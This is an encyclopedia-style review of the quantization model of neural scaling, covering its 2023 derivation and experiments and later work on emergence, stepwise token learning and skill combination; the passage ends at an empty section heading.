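# The quantization model of neural scaling since 2023: tests, criticism and later work

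## What did the 2023 paper claim, and what did its own experiments show?

The quantization model of neural scaling is a theory of why neural networks get better as they grow. According to the theory, a network acquires knowledge in separate pieces, each of which it has either learned or not, starting with those needed most often. Michaud, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They took the name from physics, where Max Planck assumed in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. In machine learning, "quantization" usually means storing a network's weights at low numerical precision, which is unrelated.

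Eric Michaud, then a physics doctoral student under Max Tegmark, led the work and has since been both the model's main public defender and its main public critic. The other authors, in order, are Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Tegmark. The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. On a personal home page, Michaud calls it the most recognizable work of the doctorate. Girit appears to have said little publicly about the model beyond one line on a projects page: "Modeling capability emergence in terms of structure in the task distribution of language." In a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud thanks Girit for comments. By Michaud's count, over a hundred papers had cited the 2023 paper by then.

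The theory addresses a puzzle about how language models improve with scale. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the average penalty for assigning low probability to the token that comes next. Some of that loss is irreducible, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Teams at Baidu and OpenAI found between 2017 and 2020 that the rest, the reducible loss, falls as a power law in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and in the amount of training data. Under a power law, each doubling of the network's size removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss.

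Single abilities often look much less regular. Small models may fail almost completely at a task that larger ones can do. Researchers call this pattern emergence, but they dispute how much of the suddenness comes from how they score the tasks. Michaud and colleagues wanted to explain both patterns together. They proposed that the smooth curve is an average over a very large number of small jumps, which happen at different scales.

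### The quanta hypothesis

A quantum, in the authors' sense, is an indivisible module that retrieves a fact, carries out an algorithm or supplies some other basic skill. Their quanta hypothesis (the "Quantization Hypothesis" in the paper) combines three assumptions:

- Many prediction problems, language among them, break down into a list of quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or it has not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has.
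- Some quanta reduce loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns them in that order. Scaling up just takes the network further down the list.
- The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. The use frequency p_k is the share of tokens on which the k-th quantum improves the prediction.

In symbols the last assumption reads

p_k = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive number and Z is the constant that makes the shares add up to one. With α = 0.34, a network needs the tenth quantum about 22 times less often than the first, and the hundredth about 480 times less often.

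To get from here to a loss curve, suppose that every token depends on at most one quantum, and that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has loss a on the tokens that those quanta serve and loss b on all the others:

L_n = a (p_1 + … + p_n) + b (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

L_n = a + (b − a) (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in the second line is the share of text that still calls for something the network has not learned. Replacing the sum by an integral gives roughly n^−α / (αZ), and so

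L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (αZ)

The constant a is the irreducible loss, and the loss above it shrinks as n^−α. The frequencies fall with the power α+1, but the loss depends on the sum of all frequencies beyond the nth, which falls with the power α.

The result does not require a and b to be the same for every quantum. Michaud and colleagues also worked out a case where a network can only guess a token from its overall frequency until it learns the right quantum, which brings the loss to zero. The curve then includes a logarithmic factor and approaches a power law only when n is large. If learning the quantum instead multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor, the logarithmic factor disappears.

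### From quanta to parameters and data

Quanta can't be counted directly, so the theory must relate their number, n, to quantities an engineer controls. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that each quantum takes up the same capacity, C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C quanta, and reducible loss falls as N^−α, so the scaling exponent for parameters, α_N, equals α.

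For data scaling, the paper assumes that a network learns a quantum only if the training set holds at least τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use quantum k. The last quantum learned, n, therefore satisfies D·p_n = τ, which gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(1+α)). Putting that into the loss formula yields α_D = α/(1+α), which is always smaller than α_N. Loss falls more slowly with data than with parameters because each further quantum is rarer than the last, so it takes more text to reach τ examples of it.

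When a network sees each example only once, the speed of learning can limit how many quanta it learns. If the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used, the number learned in S training steps grows as S^(1/(1+α)), which again gives α_S = α/(1+α).

With α = 0.34, doubling the parameters multiplies reducible loss by 2^−0.34, a cut of about 21%. The data exponent is 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25, so doubling the data cuts reducible loss by only about 16%. Halving reducible loss would take nearly 8 times the parameters or about 15 times the data. These figures apply only when the other resource is plentiful, because in this model whichever runs short first determines the number of quanta. Michaud and colleagues admitted that real networks are more flexible, because a larger one learns more from the same text, which lets an engineer trade parameters against data.

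"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" adds two assumptions to the quanta hypothesis: every quantum takes up the same amount of capacity, and each is learned after a fixed number of relevant examples. It presents them as one possible mechanism. If measured exponents did not fit the predicted relation between α_N and α_D, these assumptions could be wrong even if the quanta hypothesis were right.

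The data side of the theory had a close forerunner in *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021). Standard models with a fixed, finite number of parameters give exponents of 1/2 or 1, so Hutter looked for the simplest model that could produce the small exponents seen in practice. In his model, each example has one discrete feature, and the learner memorises the feature's label the first time it sees it. The learner therefore errs only on features it hasn't seen before. If feature i appears with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is the sum over all features of θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n, where each term is the probability that feature i was absent from the first n examples and appears in the next one. When θ_i ∝ i^−(α+1), the error falls as n^−β with β = α/(1+α), which is the same data exponent as in the quantization model.

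In Hutter's analysis, feature frequencies that fall off exponentially, far faster than any power law, still produce a power-law learning curve, but with an exponent of 1. A straight line on a log-log plot is therefore poor evidence for power-law frequencies, and the small size of the exponent is better evidence.

Michaud and colleagues called Hutter's model arguably the closest prior work to theirs and named three differences. In Hutter's model, one example is enough to learn a feature, which makes individual learning curves very noisy, whereas their model sets the threshold well above one example, which smooths the curves. They also covered scaling in parameters, which Hutter had not, and applied the idea to real networks.

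### An artificial task with known quanta

Before turning to language, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" introduces a task, multitask sparse parity, whose quanta are known in advance. Each input is a string of zeros and ones in two parts. In the main experiment, the first part had 500 control bits. Exactly one of them was on, and its position determined which of 500 subtasks the network had to do. The second part had 100 random task bits. Each subtask had its own fixed set of three task bits, and the network had to determine whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common than others, with frequencies following a power law at α = 0.4.

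"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports experiments on small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, trained on 10,000 to 5 million examples. Average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. Loss on each subtask, however, stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order from the most common subtask to the rarest. Results were noisier across network sizes than across amounts of data, possibly because the random starting weights affect which subtasks a network learns.

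So the mechanism can work in a real network, given data of the right kind. The exponents matched less well, as the authors reported in an appendix:

| Exponent | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (α_N) | α | Below α when α is small, above it when α is large |
| Training steps (α_S) | α/(1+α), or 0.29 at α = 0.4 | Consistently higher, 0.45 at α = 0.4 |
| Data (α_D) | α/(1+α) | Substantially higher when α is small |

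For training steps, Michaud and colleagues traced the gap to rare subtasks, which the network learned faster than they had expected. Learning time grew as p_k^−0.81, rather than the theory's p_k^−1. This explains only part of the gap, because putting 0.81 into the model's formula raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to about 0.35, still well below 0.45. The finite number of subtasks may explain some of the rest. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, and with only 500, the loss drops faster as the network nears the end of the list.

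"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" suggests that its own procedure may have distorted the result for data scaling. It recorded each network's lowest loss, but some networks learned more subtasks after reaching that point. The total number of subtasks a network eventually learned grew about as D^(1/(1+α)), as predicted.

The order in which subtasks are learned and the number learned are better evidence for the hypothesis than the fit of the exponents, since they test the mechanism directly. The measured exponent can differ substantially from α even on a task designed to satisfy the hypothesis, so nobody can read α off a language model's loss curve with much precision.

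### Loss curves of single tokens in language models

For natural text, there is no list of subtasks to check against. Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss of seven of these models on each of about 10 million tokens of test text. The models ranged from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding parameters, which convert tokens to and from vectors.

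Average loss across the six smaller Pythia models followed a power law with α_N = 0.083. The largest model did not fit the trend, and the paper excluded it from the measurement. Pythia's training curves gave α_S between 0.037 and 0.06, below the 0.077 that the theory predicts from α_N = 0.083. Exponents from earlier studies were too messy to settle whether the theory's prediction holds.

In the artificial task, a network had either solved a subtask or not, so losses clustered at two values. In the Pythia models, losses on single tokens had only one peak. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models reached them on more tokens. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

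*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* then tracks the loss on individual tokens from the smallest model to the largest. Loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes. The paper borrows terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. In *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, an interview from July 2023, Michaud said that the abrupt curves seemed more often to involve facts, while the smooth ones might reflect many heuristics adding up.

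These labels interpret the curves on the assumption that quanta exist, and *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* acknowledges that learning might have no underlying discreteness. The experiments also used only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise. The derivation of the power law treats every token as monogenic, but by the paper's own interpretation most tokens in natural text are polygenic. In a short talk with the same title, Michaud (2023) said it was "kind of complicated" whether the story describes language modeling.

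### Looking for quanta in the gradients

The most ambitious experiment was an attempt to find a language model's quanta automatically by comparing gradients. The gradient for a token measures how the loss on that token would change with a small change to each of the network's parameters. If the network uses the same internal mechanisms to predict two tokens, their gradients should point in similar directions.

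Michaud and colleagues applied this to the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. They picked 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability of at least about 90%, excluding many that it could get right by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. They then computed the similarity between every pair of gradients and used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

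Many of the groups were coherent. One collected cases where the next token continued a numerical sequence. Another held line breaks in documents with lines of limited length, which a model can predict only by tracking the lengths of the previous lines. In most groups, the token to be predicted was always the same, but on inspection the authors found that the model usually predicted it for a shared reason. A model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results, including a group for "time" after "Once upon a".

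Other groups were incoherent. In the interview, Michaud described some as "junk" and explained that the algorithm has to assign every token to a group. The method also assigns each token to only one group, so it assumes the discreteness that one would want to test for. The coherent groups are good evidence that a small model has recognisable, reusable skills, but much weaker evidence that all its abilities are made up of such skills.

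The authors used the sizes of the groups to test the power law. If each group corresponds to a quantum, its size estimates how often that quantum is used. With α_N = 0.083, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic axes should then have a slope of about −1.08. Combining runs with different numbers of groups, the authors measured a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and called the agreement tentative.

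In the language model, a slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, almost three times the value from the loss curve. An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so doubling a network's parameters could remove anywhere from about 3% to about 26% of its reducible loss. The true uncertainty may be larger, because on multitask sparse parity the method returned a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4, an error of 0.3.

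## Are skills separate units that are learned all at once?

In the 2023 experiments, small networks learned the subtasks of an artificial task separately and suddenly. The results for language models were less clear, because loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. Critics have since asked whether the sudden changes are real, and whether learning is gradual even where the loss drops abruptly.

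### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many abilities appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose five successive models do sums with five-digit answers and get each digit right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The average number of wrong digits falls in even steps from 2.5 to 0.5. If only a perfect answer counts, and errors on different digits are independent, the models score 3%, 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%. The first model seems unable to add and the last seems to have learned how, although accuracy per digit rose by the same amount at each step.

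Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. They also examined abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model's top choice is the correct option.

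Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence has gaps. The score they used to detect jumps on BIG-Bench divides a model family's total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models, and it can miss a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. They fall below the threshold for emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, began to improve only once a model's overall loss had fallen below a threshold. This held even when the metric was changed to the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues had left room for such cases by writing that only some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages.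 They called the quanta idea "a very interesting hypothesis".

The scoring rule can't explain the abrupt curves in the 2023 paper on quanta, because loss on a single token is a continuous measure. But loss on most tokens changes smoothly, as Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, which is a difficulty for the quantization hypothesis. Michaud replies in the January 2026 essay that the effects of many quanta can add up in the loss on one token.

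A model's loss on a multiple-choice question can fall in several modest steps even if the model learns each relevant fact completely or not at all. The answer is a single letter, but predicting it may require familiarity with the format as well as several facts. Suppose a model has learned only to reply with one of four letters, so it gives the right one a probability of 1/4. Its loss is then 2 bits. Learning a fact that rules out one wrong option raises the probability to 1/3 and cuts the loss to about 1.6 bits. Ruling out a second option brings the loss to 1 bit, and ruling out the third brings it to zero. Averaging over thousands of questions would smooth out even these steps.

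The reply makes smooth curves compatible with discrete learning, but it gives no reason to prefer discrete learning to gradual learning. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because both abrupt and smooth token curves now fit it.

### Sharp drops and random seeds

Naomi Saphra of Harvard's Kempner Institute objected that the sharp drops in loss might be noise. Loss on one token in one context fluctuates, so a search through millions of curves will find some steep drops by chance. Michaud checked this with several training runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, each with a different random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Many drops appeared with one seed and not with others, but some recurred across seeds.

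The drops that recurred across runs are unlikely to be noise. A drop that appears in only some runs is harder to interpret, because it could be noise or could reflect a real skill that the model learns only in those runs. Telling the two apart takes many more seeds.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size, and then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that could not. Beyond a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one network per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or a steady improvement, depending on the seed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues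 switched to a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of language models. They made 80 copies of the version with 500 million parameters, each with different random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies stayed near 0% on MMLU while others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing among four options. Loss on the questions also formed separate clusters, but overall training loss did not. In the same test, all copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or higher.

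This is good evidence that a language model can have or lack a skill, and that average loss can hide the difference. However, the two groups differed mainly in whether they could answer in the required format, which leaves little room for partial success. A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues gave a more mixed result. Networks learned to turn English statements into questions, and those with six layers mostly applied the correct rule either to every test sentence or to none. Networks with three layers learned the rule partially, getting about 70% right, and runs with different random seeds did not split into two groups.

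### Gradual progress under a flat loss curve

Even a drop in error that recurs in every run can be the end of a slow process. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues later used for their artificial subtasks. The network has to learn which bit positions matter. In most of the experiments, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell rapidly.

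Barak and colleagues found evidence that the network learns the relevant positions gradually rather than finding them by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but they saw no early successes in a million trials. The time to success depended strongly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network was trained on. Their mathematical analysis suggests that the gradient slightly favours the relevant positions from the start. Training gradually amplifies this advantage, but the loss barely changes until the advantage is large enough to change the network's answers. For an idealised network, they proved that the error stays at 49% or more, close to chance, for nearly all of the time before it solves the task.

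The weights therefore change gradually even on the kind of task that best illustrates sudden learning. This does not affect the 2023 derivation of the power law, which only needs the loss to drop in steps, but the idea that a network either has a module or lacks it is harder to defend, since a network on the plateau has already built part of the solution. The loss does not always drop in a step, either. Two of the larger networks that Barak and colleagues tested used polynomials as their activation function, the operation that each neuron applies to its input. The error of these networks fell steadily from the beginning, with no initial plateau.

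### Sudden changes under a smooth loss curve

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes hidden by a smooth loss curve. The loss curve of a polygenic token mixes the effects of several skills, and their method separates these effects by the direction in which training moves the network's parameters.

All the parameters together, written θ, define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and each training step moves that point. For a token x and a direction b, the loss change that comes from movement along b between checkpoints t and t+1 is approximately

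⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩

The first factor measures how steeply the token's loss changes along b, and the second measures how far the parameters moved in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues added a correction for curvature. They chose directions in which the loss has the most curvature, and for each one they grouped tokens whose losses changed at similar times. A token can belong to different groups for different directions, which the 2023 gradient clustering did not allow.

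The new method was first tested on a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, which requires the skill of carrying a one into the next column. When tokens were grouped by their ordinary loss curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group, not far from the rate at which random digits produce a carry. With the new method, carries made up 97% of the best group. The method was also tested on a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

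The carrying result supports Michaud's reply because it shows a recognisable skill that is not visible in the token's own loss curve. It is weaker evidence that such skills are learned suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changes most, and even a gentle curve has such a point, so their count of hidden breakthroughs is a better measure of when changes happen than of how abrupt they are. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, about half of all tokens on average. Both models had only three layers, and Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that a single direction may still combine several concepts.

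### Fitting a step to each token's loss

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, worked at a much larger scale. At the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, they carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and as many as 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted each token's loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that passes from one plateau to another:

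ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The drop has its midpoint at τ, which Wang and colleagues call the token's learning time. The drop has size Δ and steepness λ, and ℓ_post is the loss after it.

When Wang and colleagues lined up the drops by learning time, the average shape was nearly the same for tokens learned early and late. The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many early and progressively fewer later. The researchers used this distribution and one average drop to closely rebuild the rate at which validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) fell. The method worked for training steps, data and model size. In a further check on networks with 19 million parameters, the rebuilt curve accounted for between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variation in the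 real one.

This resembles the 2023 proposal, but a localized drop is not necessarily all-or-nothing, because a sigmoid with a small λ falls gradually. Wang and colleagues write that they use the sigmoid "not to claim exact logistic dynamics". The rebuilt curve is also weak evidence that the drops are instant, because instant and fairly gradual drops would give almost the same curve when learning times are spread widely across training.

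It is also unclear how well the sigmoid describes single tokens, because Wang and colleagues do not report the share of tokens it fits well. They show examples with an especially clear signal and show that the average of all the fits matches the average loss. The averages could match even if many individual fits were poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The formula also allows only one drop per token, so if a polygenic token's loss fell in three small steps, the fit could merge them into one broad transition.

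The width of the transitions is also unclear, because the paper lists λ without a unit. A sigmoid completes the middle 80% of its drop over about 4.4/λ, so the median λ of 0.313 gives a width of about 14 units, which can't be converted into a share of the training run. Wang and colleagues have released a million token curves, which others could use to measure both the fit and the width.

Their results on random seeds seem to conflict with Michaud's check. In three runs with different seeds, they found that loss on the same token fell at about the same time and in much the same way. However, they based this finding on representative examples, whereas Michaud checked sharp drops. Choosing the steepest drops in one run favours drops that were exaggerated by chance, so fewer of them should recur in other runs. Model size may matter too, since the smaller Qwen model varied more between seeds than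 the larger one.

An experiment on artificial arithmetic problems suggests how both findings could be right. Wang and colleagues trained two networks on different mixes of easy and hard problems, and ranked 5,955 test problems by when each network learned them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, but they agreed less on problems learned late. The networks learned the problems in broadly the same order, although the exact position of individual problems varied.

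Learning times were also useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues used a reference model to estimate when each of a billion tokens was learned. They then resumed training at step 2,000, giving more weight to text with many tokens that the reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and less to text with few. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix. The gain doesn't depend on sudden learning, because a second version of the method, which predicted progress on each piece of text with a smooth power law instead of a sigmoid, gave a similar speed-up of about 12%.

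### Looking for units inside networks

Another approach is to look for units in a model's internal activity using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent this activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of text, which makes them natural candidates for quanta.

The number of features depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, one feature often divides into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an example in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of encoding computer data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The method gives no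 natural point at which to stop splitting. The quantization model needs one because it ranks quanta by frequency of use, and every split changes both the number of units and their frequencies.

Some skills may not consist of separate features. One of the clearest groups in the 2023 clustering experiment contained line breaks in text with limited line length. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied this skill in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). To predict a line break, the model tracks the number of characters in the current line. It represents this count as a position on a smoothly curved surface, where similar counts lie close together. A sparse autoencoder divides the surface into overlapping features, each covering a range of counts, but a finer or coarser division is also possible.

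The whole newline-counting mechanism could still be one quantum. But a count can be more or less precise, so a network might also learn the skill gradually. The study can't show whether that happens, because it examined only a finished model, not its training.

Michaud's 2026 essay offers a "weak quanta hypothesis" as an alternative to the strong claim that everything a network learns divides into all-or-nothing units. The weak hypothesis doesn't require indivisible units, only that networks learn many different things at different points and that the resulting improvements add up to a smooth curve. Wang and colleagues' results fit the weak hypothesis much better than the strong one.

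Michaud admits that no clean experiment could now refute the strong version. If the loss on a token falls smoothly, a defender can say that several quanta contribute to it, and if a feature splits, that the true quanta are smaller. A test would need a method for identifying quanta that is specified in advance, and no one has yet found a reliable one for language models.

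## Do skills build on one another?

In the quantization model, quanta are independent, and a network learns them in order of how often they help predict text. Many human skills depend on earlier ones. A child who can't subtract can't do long division, however many problems the teacher sets. If the same is true of networks, frequency alone doesn't determine what they learn next.

### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

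In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) built a theory around combinations of skills. They represent language as a graph that links each piece of text to the skills a reader needs to understand it. One example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To understand it, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, follow cause and effect, and know something about councils and protests.

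The theory measures understanding with imagined multiple-choice questions about each text, such as "Who feared violence?" A model's competence on a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill. Its competence on a combination of skills is the same share for texts that require all of them. Competence can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, unlike a quantum, which a network either has or lacks.

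Arora and Goyal do not try to explain why loss falls with scale. They start from the scaling law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla models, in which ten times the parameters and ten times the data roughly halve the reducible loss. A lower loss means wrong answers on fewer texts, but the remaining errors might pile up on the same skills. A result about random graphs limits how far this can go. Suppose that a model fails on a share θ of texts and that each text needs k random skills. Then at most a share q of skills can have an error rate above r, provided that

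k θ D(qr/θ ‖ q) > H(θ)

where D(x ‖ q) = x log₂(x/q) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − q))

and H(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)

If a share q of skills had error rate r, they would receive a share qr/θ of all the lines from failed texts, whereas chance would give them only q. D measures how unlikely that imbalance is, and H(θ) allows for the many possible sets of failed texts. If 10% of texts fail and there are 16 skills per text, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of about 24% or less. If only 5% of texts fail, that limit drops to about 13%.

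Arora and Goyal extend the result to combinations of skills by joining texts in pairs. If a tenfold increase in scale halves a model's loss, the larger model fails on a pair of texts about as often as the smaller one failed on a single text. If each text needs k random skills, a pair needs 2k, which can be grouped into k random pairs of skills. The theorem therefore gives the larger model the same guarantee for pairs of skills as it gave the smaller model for single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to combinations of four. With 10,000 basic skills there are about 10³² combinations of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so a model competent on most of them must handle combinations it has never seen.

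The result rests on these assumptions:

- The scaling law holds for text that was not in the training set but comes from the same distribution.
- Loss on the imagined questions closely tracks the reducible loss on ordinary text, to within a factor of about 1.1.
- Every text needs exactly k skills, and each is an independent random draw.
- There are far more texts than skills.

The assumption of random draws is the most doubtful, because skills cluster in real text. For example, a proof is more likely to need algebra than irony. Much of the conclusion also follows from the scaling law itself, because if new text consists mostly of new combinations of skills, a model with a low loss on that text must already handle new combinations. Arora and Goyal's theory quantifies this ability but doesn't explain how a network acquires it, and they deliberately avoid defining what it means to combine skills.

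Arora and Goyal use the scaling law to explain skills, which reverses the explanation given by Michaud and his co-authors. Combining the two theories to explain both skills and the scaling law would therefore be circular. Arora and Goyal's argument would work whatever caused the scaling law, so evidence for their theory is not evidence for quanta. In both theories, though, models become competent at common skills sooner than at rare ones.

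### The Skill-Mix test

Arora, Goyal and several co-authors turned the idea into a test of chatbots called *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). The test uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. A chatbot had to write a text on a random topic that showed k random skills in at most k − 1 sentences. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers checked samples. The table shows how often the best of three answers got full marks. In the harshest version, the researchers removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer named.

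| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harshest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of the combinations could have appeared in GPT-4's training data. They used the frequencies of skills and topics in RedPajama, a public collection of training text, to calculate that it would contain at most 7% of the combinations with five skills and at most 0.1% of those with six. In the harshest version, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the combinations with five skills and 8% of those with six. So more than a third of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, involved new combinations.

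The calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and that GPT-4's undisclosed training data resembled RedPajama. Even so, the estimate for six skills leaves a wide margin for error. The result is good evidence that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, could combine skills in new ways, although it did part of the grading itself.

Skill-Mix doesn't test the prediction that ten times the scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest, but both learned from the same data, and the prediction requires ten times the data as well. The test also doesn't show the order in which models learn skills, because it examined only finished models.

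### Learning one skill after another

Even unrelated skills may affect one another by competing during training. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. Three of these researchers, Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, also co-wrote the 2023 paper. If learning time were inversely proportional to frequency, as the 2023 model assumes, the rare task would take ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to improve rapidly on it just after mastering the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect and describe it with three models, each simpler than the last.

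In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the level of a skill is how far training has moved the network in that direction. When there are more skills than parameters, the directions overlap, so progress on one skill can help or harm another. In simulations, performance on some skills ended up worse than random guessing.

In this model, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, determines whether the Domino effect appears. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill that is a tenth as frequent produces changes a tenth as large. Sign gradient descent changes every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to decide whether to increase or decrease it. The most common unlearned skill has the largest gradient, so it determines the direction for almost every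 parameter. Once the network has learned that skill, its gradient vanishes and the next skill advances at full speed. Adam, a popular optimizer, falls between the two.

The Resource model leaves out the geometry and treats skills as competitors for a limited amount of learning:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + N_0)

Here u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, p_i is the skill's frequency, η is the overall speed of learning, and N_0 represents effort lost to noise and other causes. The Domino model is the special case in which no effort is lost and each skill is far more common than the next. The network then learns the skills one at a time, each in the same time t_0.

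After S steps, the network has therefore learned n = S/t_0 skills. Reducible loss still falls as n^−α, because the loss depends only on the frequencies of the skills that remain. Since n is proportional to S, loss also falls as S^−α, so α_S = α_N = α. In the 2023 model, α_S was smaller, at α/(1+α). With α = 0.34, halving the reducible loss takes about 8 times as many steps in the Domino model, compared with about 15 times as many in the 2023 model.

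The result doesn't require skills to be learned in strict sequence, which would be unrealistic for a power law. With α = 0.34, the hundredth skill is only about 1% more common than the next, so a network would learn the two almost together. Even so, if N_0 is zero, the total amount learned grows at the constant rate η whatever the frequencies, because the numerator and denominator cancel when the Resource equations are summed over all skills. If N_0 is much larger than the rest of the denominator, each skill advances in proportion to its own frequency, which gives the 2023 exponent. The two formulas for α_S are therefore opposite extremes of one model, and the amount of wasted effort determines which is more accurate.

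Liu and colleagues tested this on multitask sparse parity, the artificial task from the 2023 paper, with several settings of Adam. For the settings that performed best, both α_S and α_N tended to fall between α/(1+α) and α. Changing only the settings changed the exponents, so skill frequencies cannot fully determine them. The 2023 paper's measurement, α_S = 0.45 at α = 0.4, is above both predictions.

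For language models, the researchers cite a later refit of the Chinchilla data, which gives exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.37 for data, compared with 0.34 and 0.28 in the original fit. The refit is closer to the Domino model but supports it only weakly, because a data exponent equals a step exponent only under particular training conditions.

Overlap between skills may matter as much as the optimizer. If skill frequencies fall as 1/k (α = 0), the 2023 model and the Domino model both predict α_N = 0, but in simulations of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills, α_N was about 0.34.

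### Skills that need other skills

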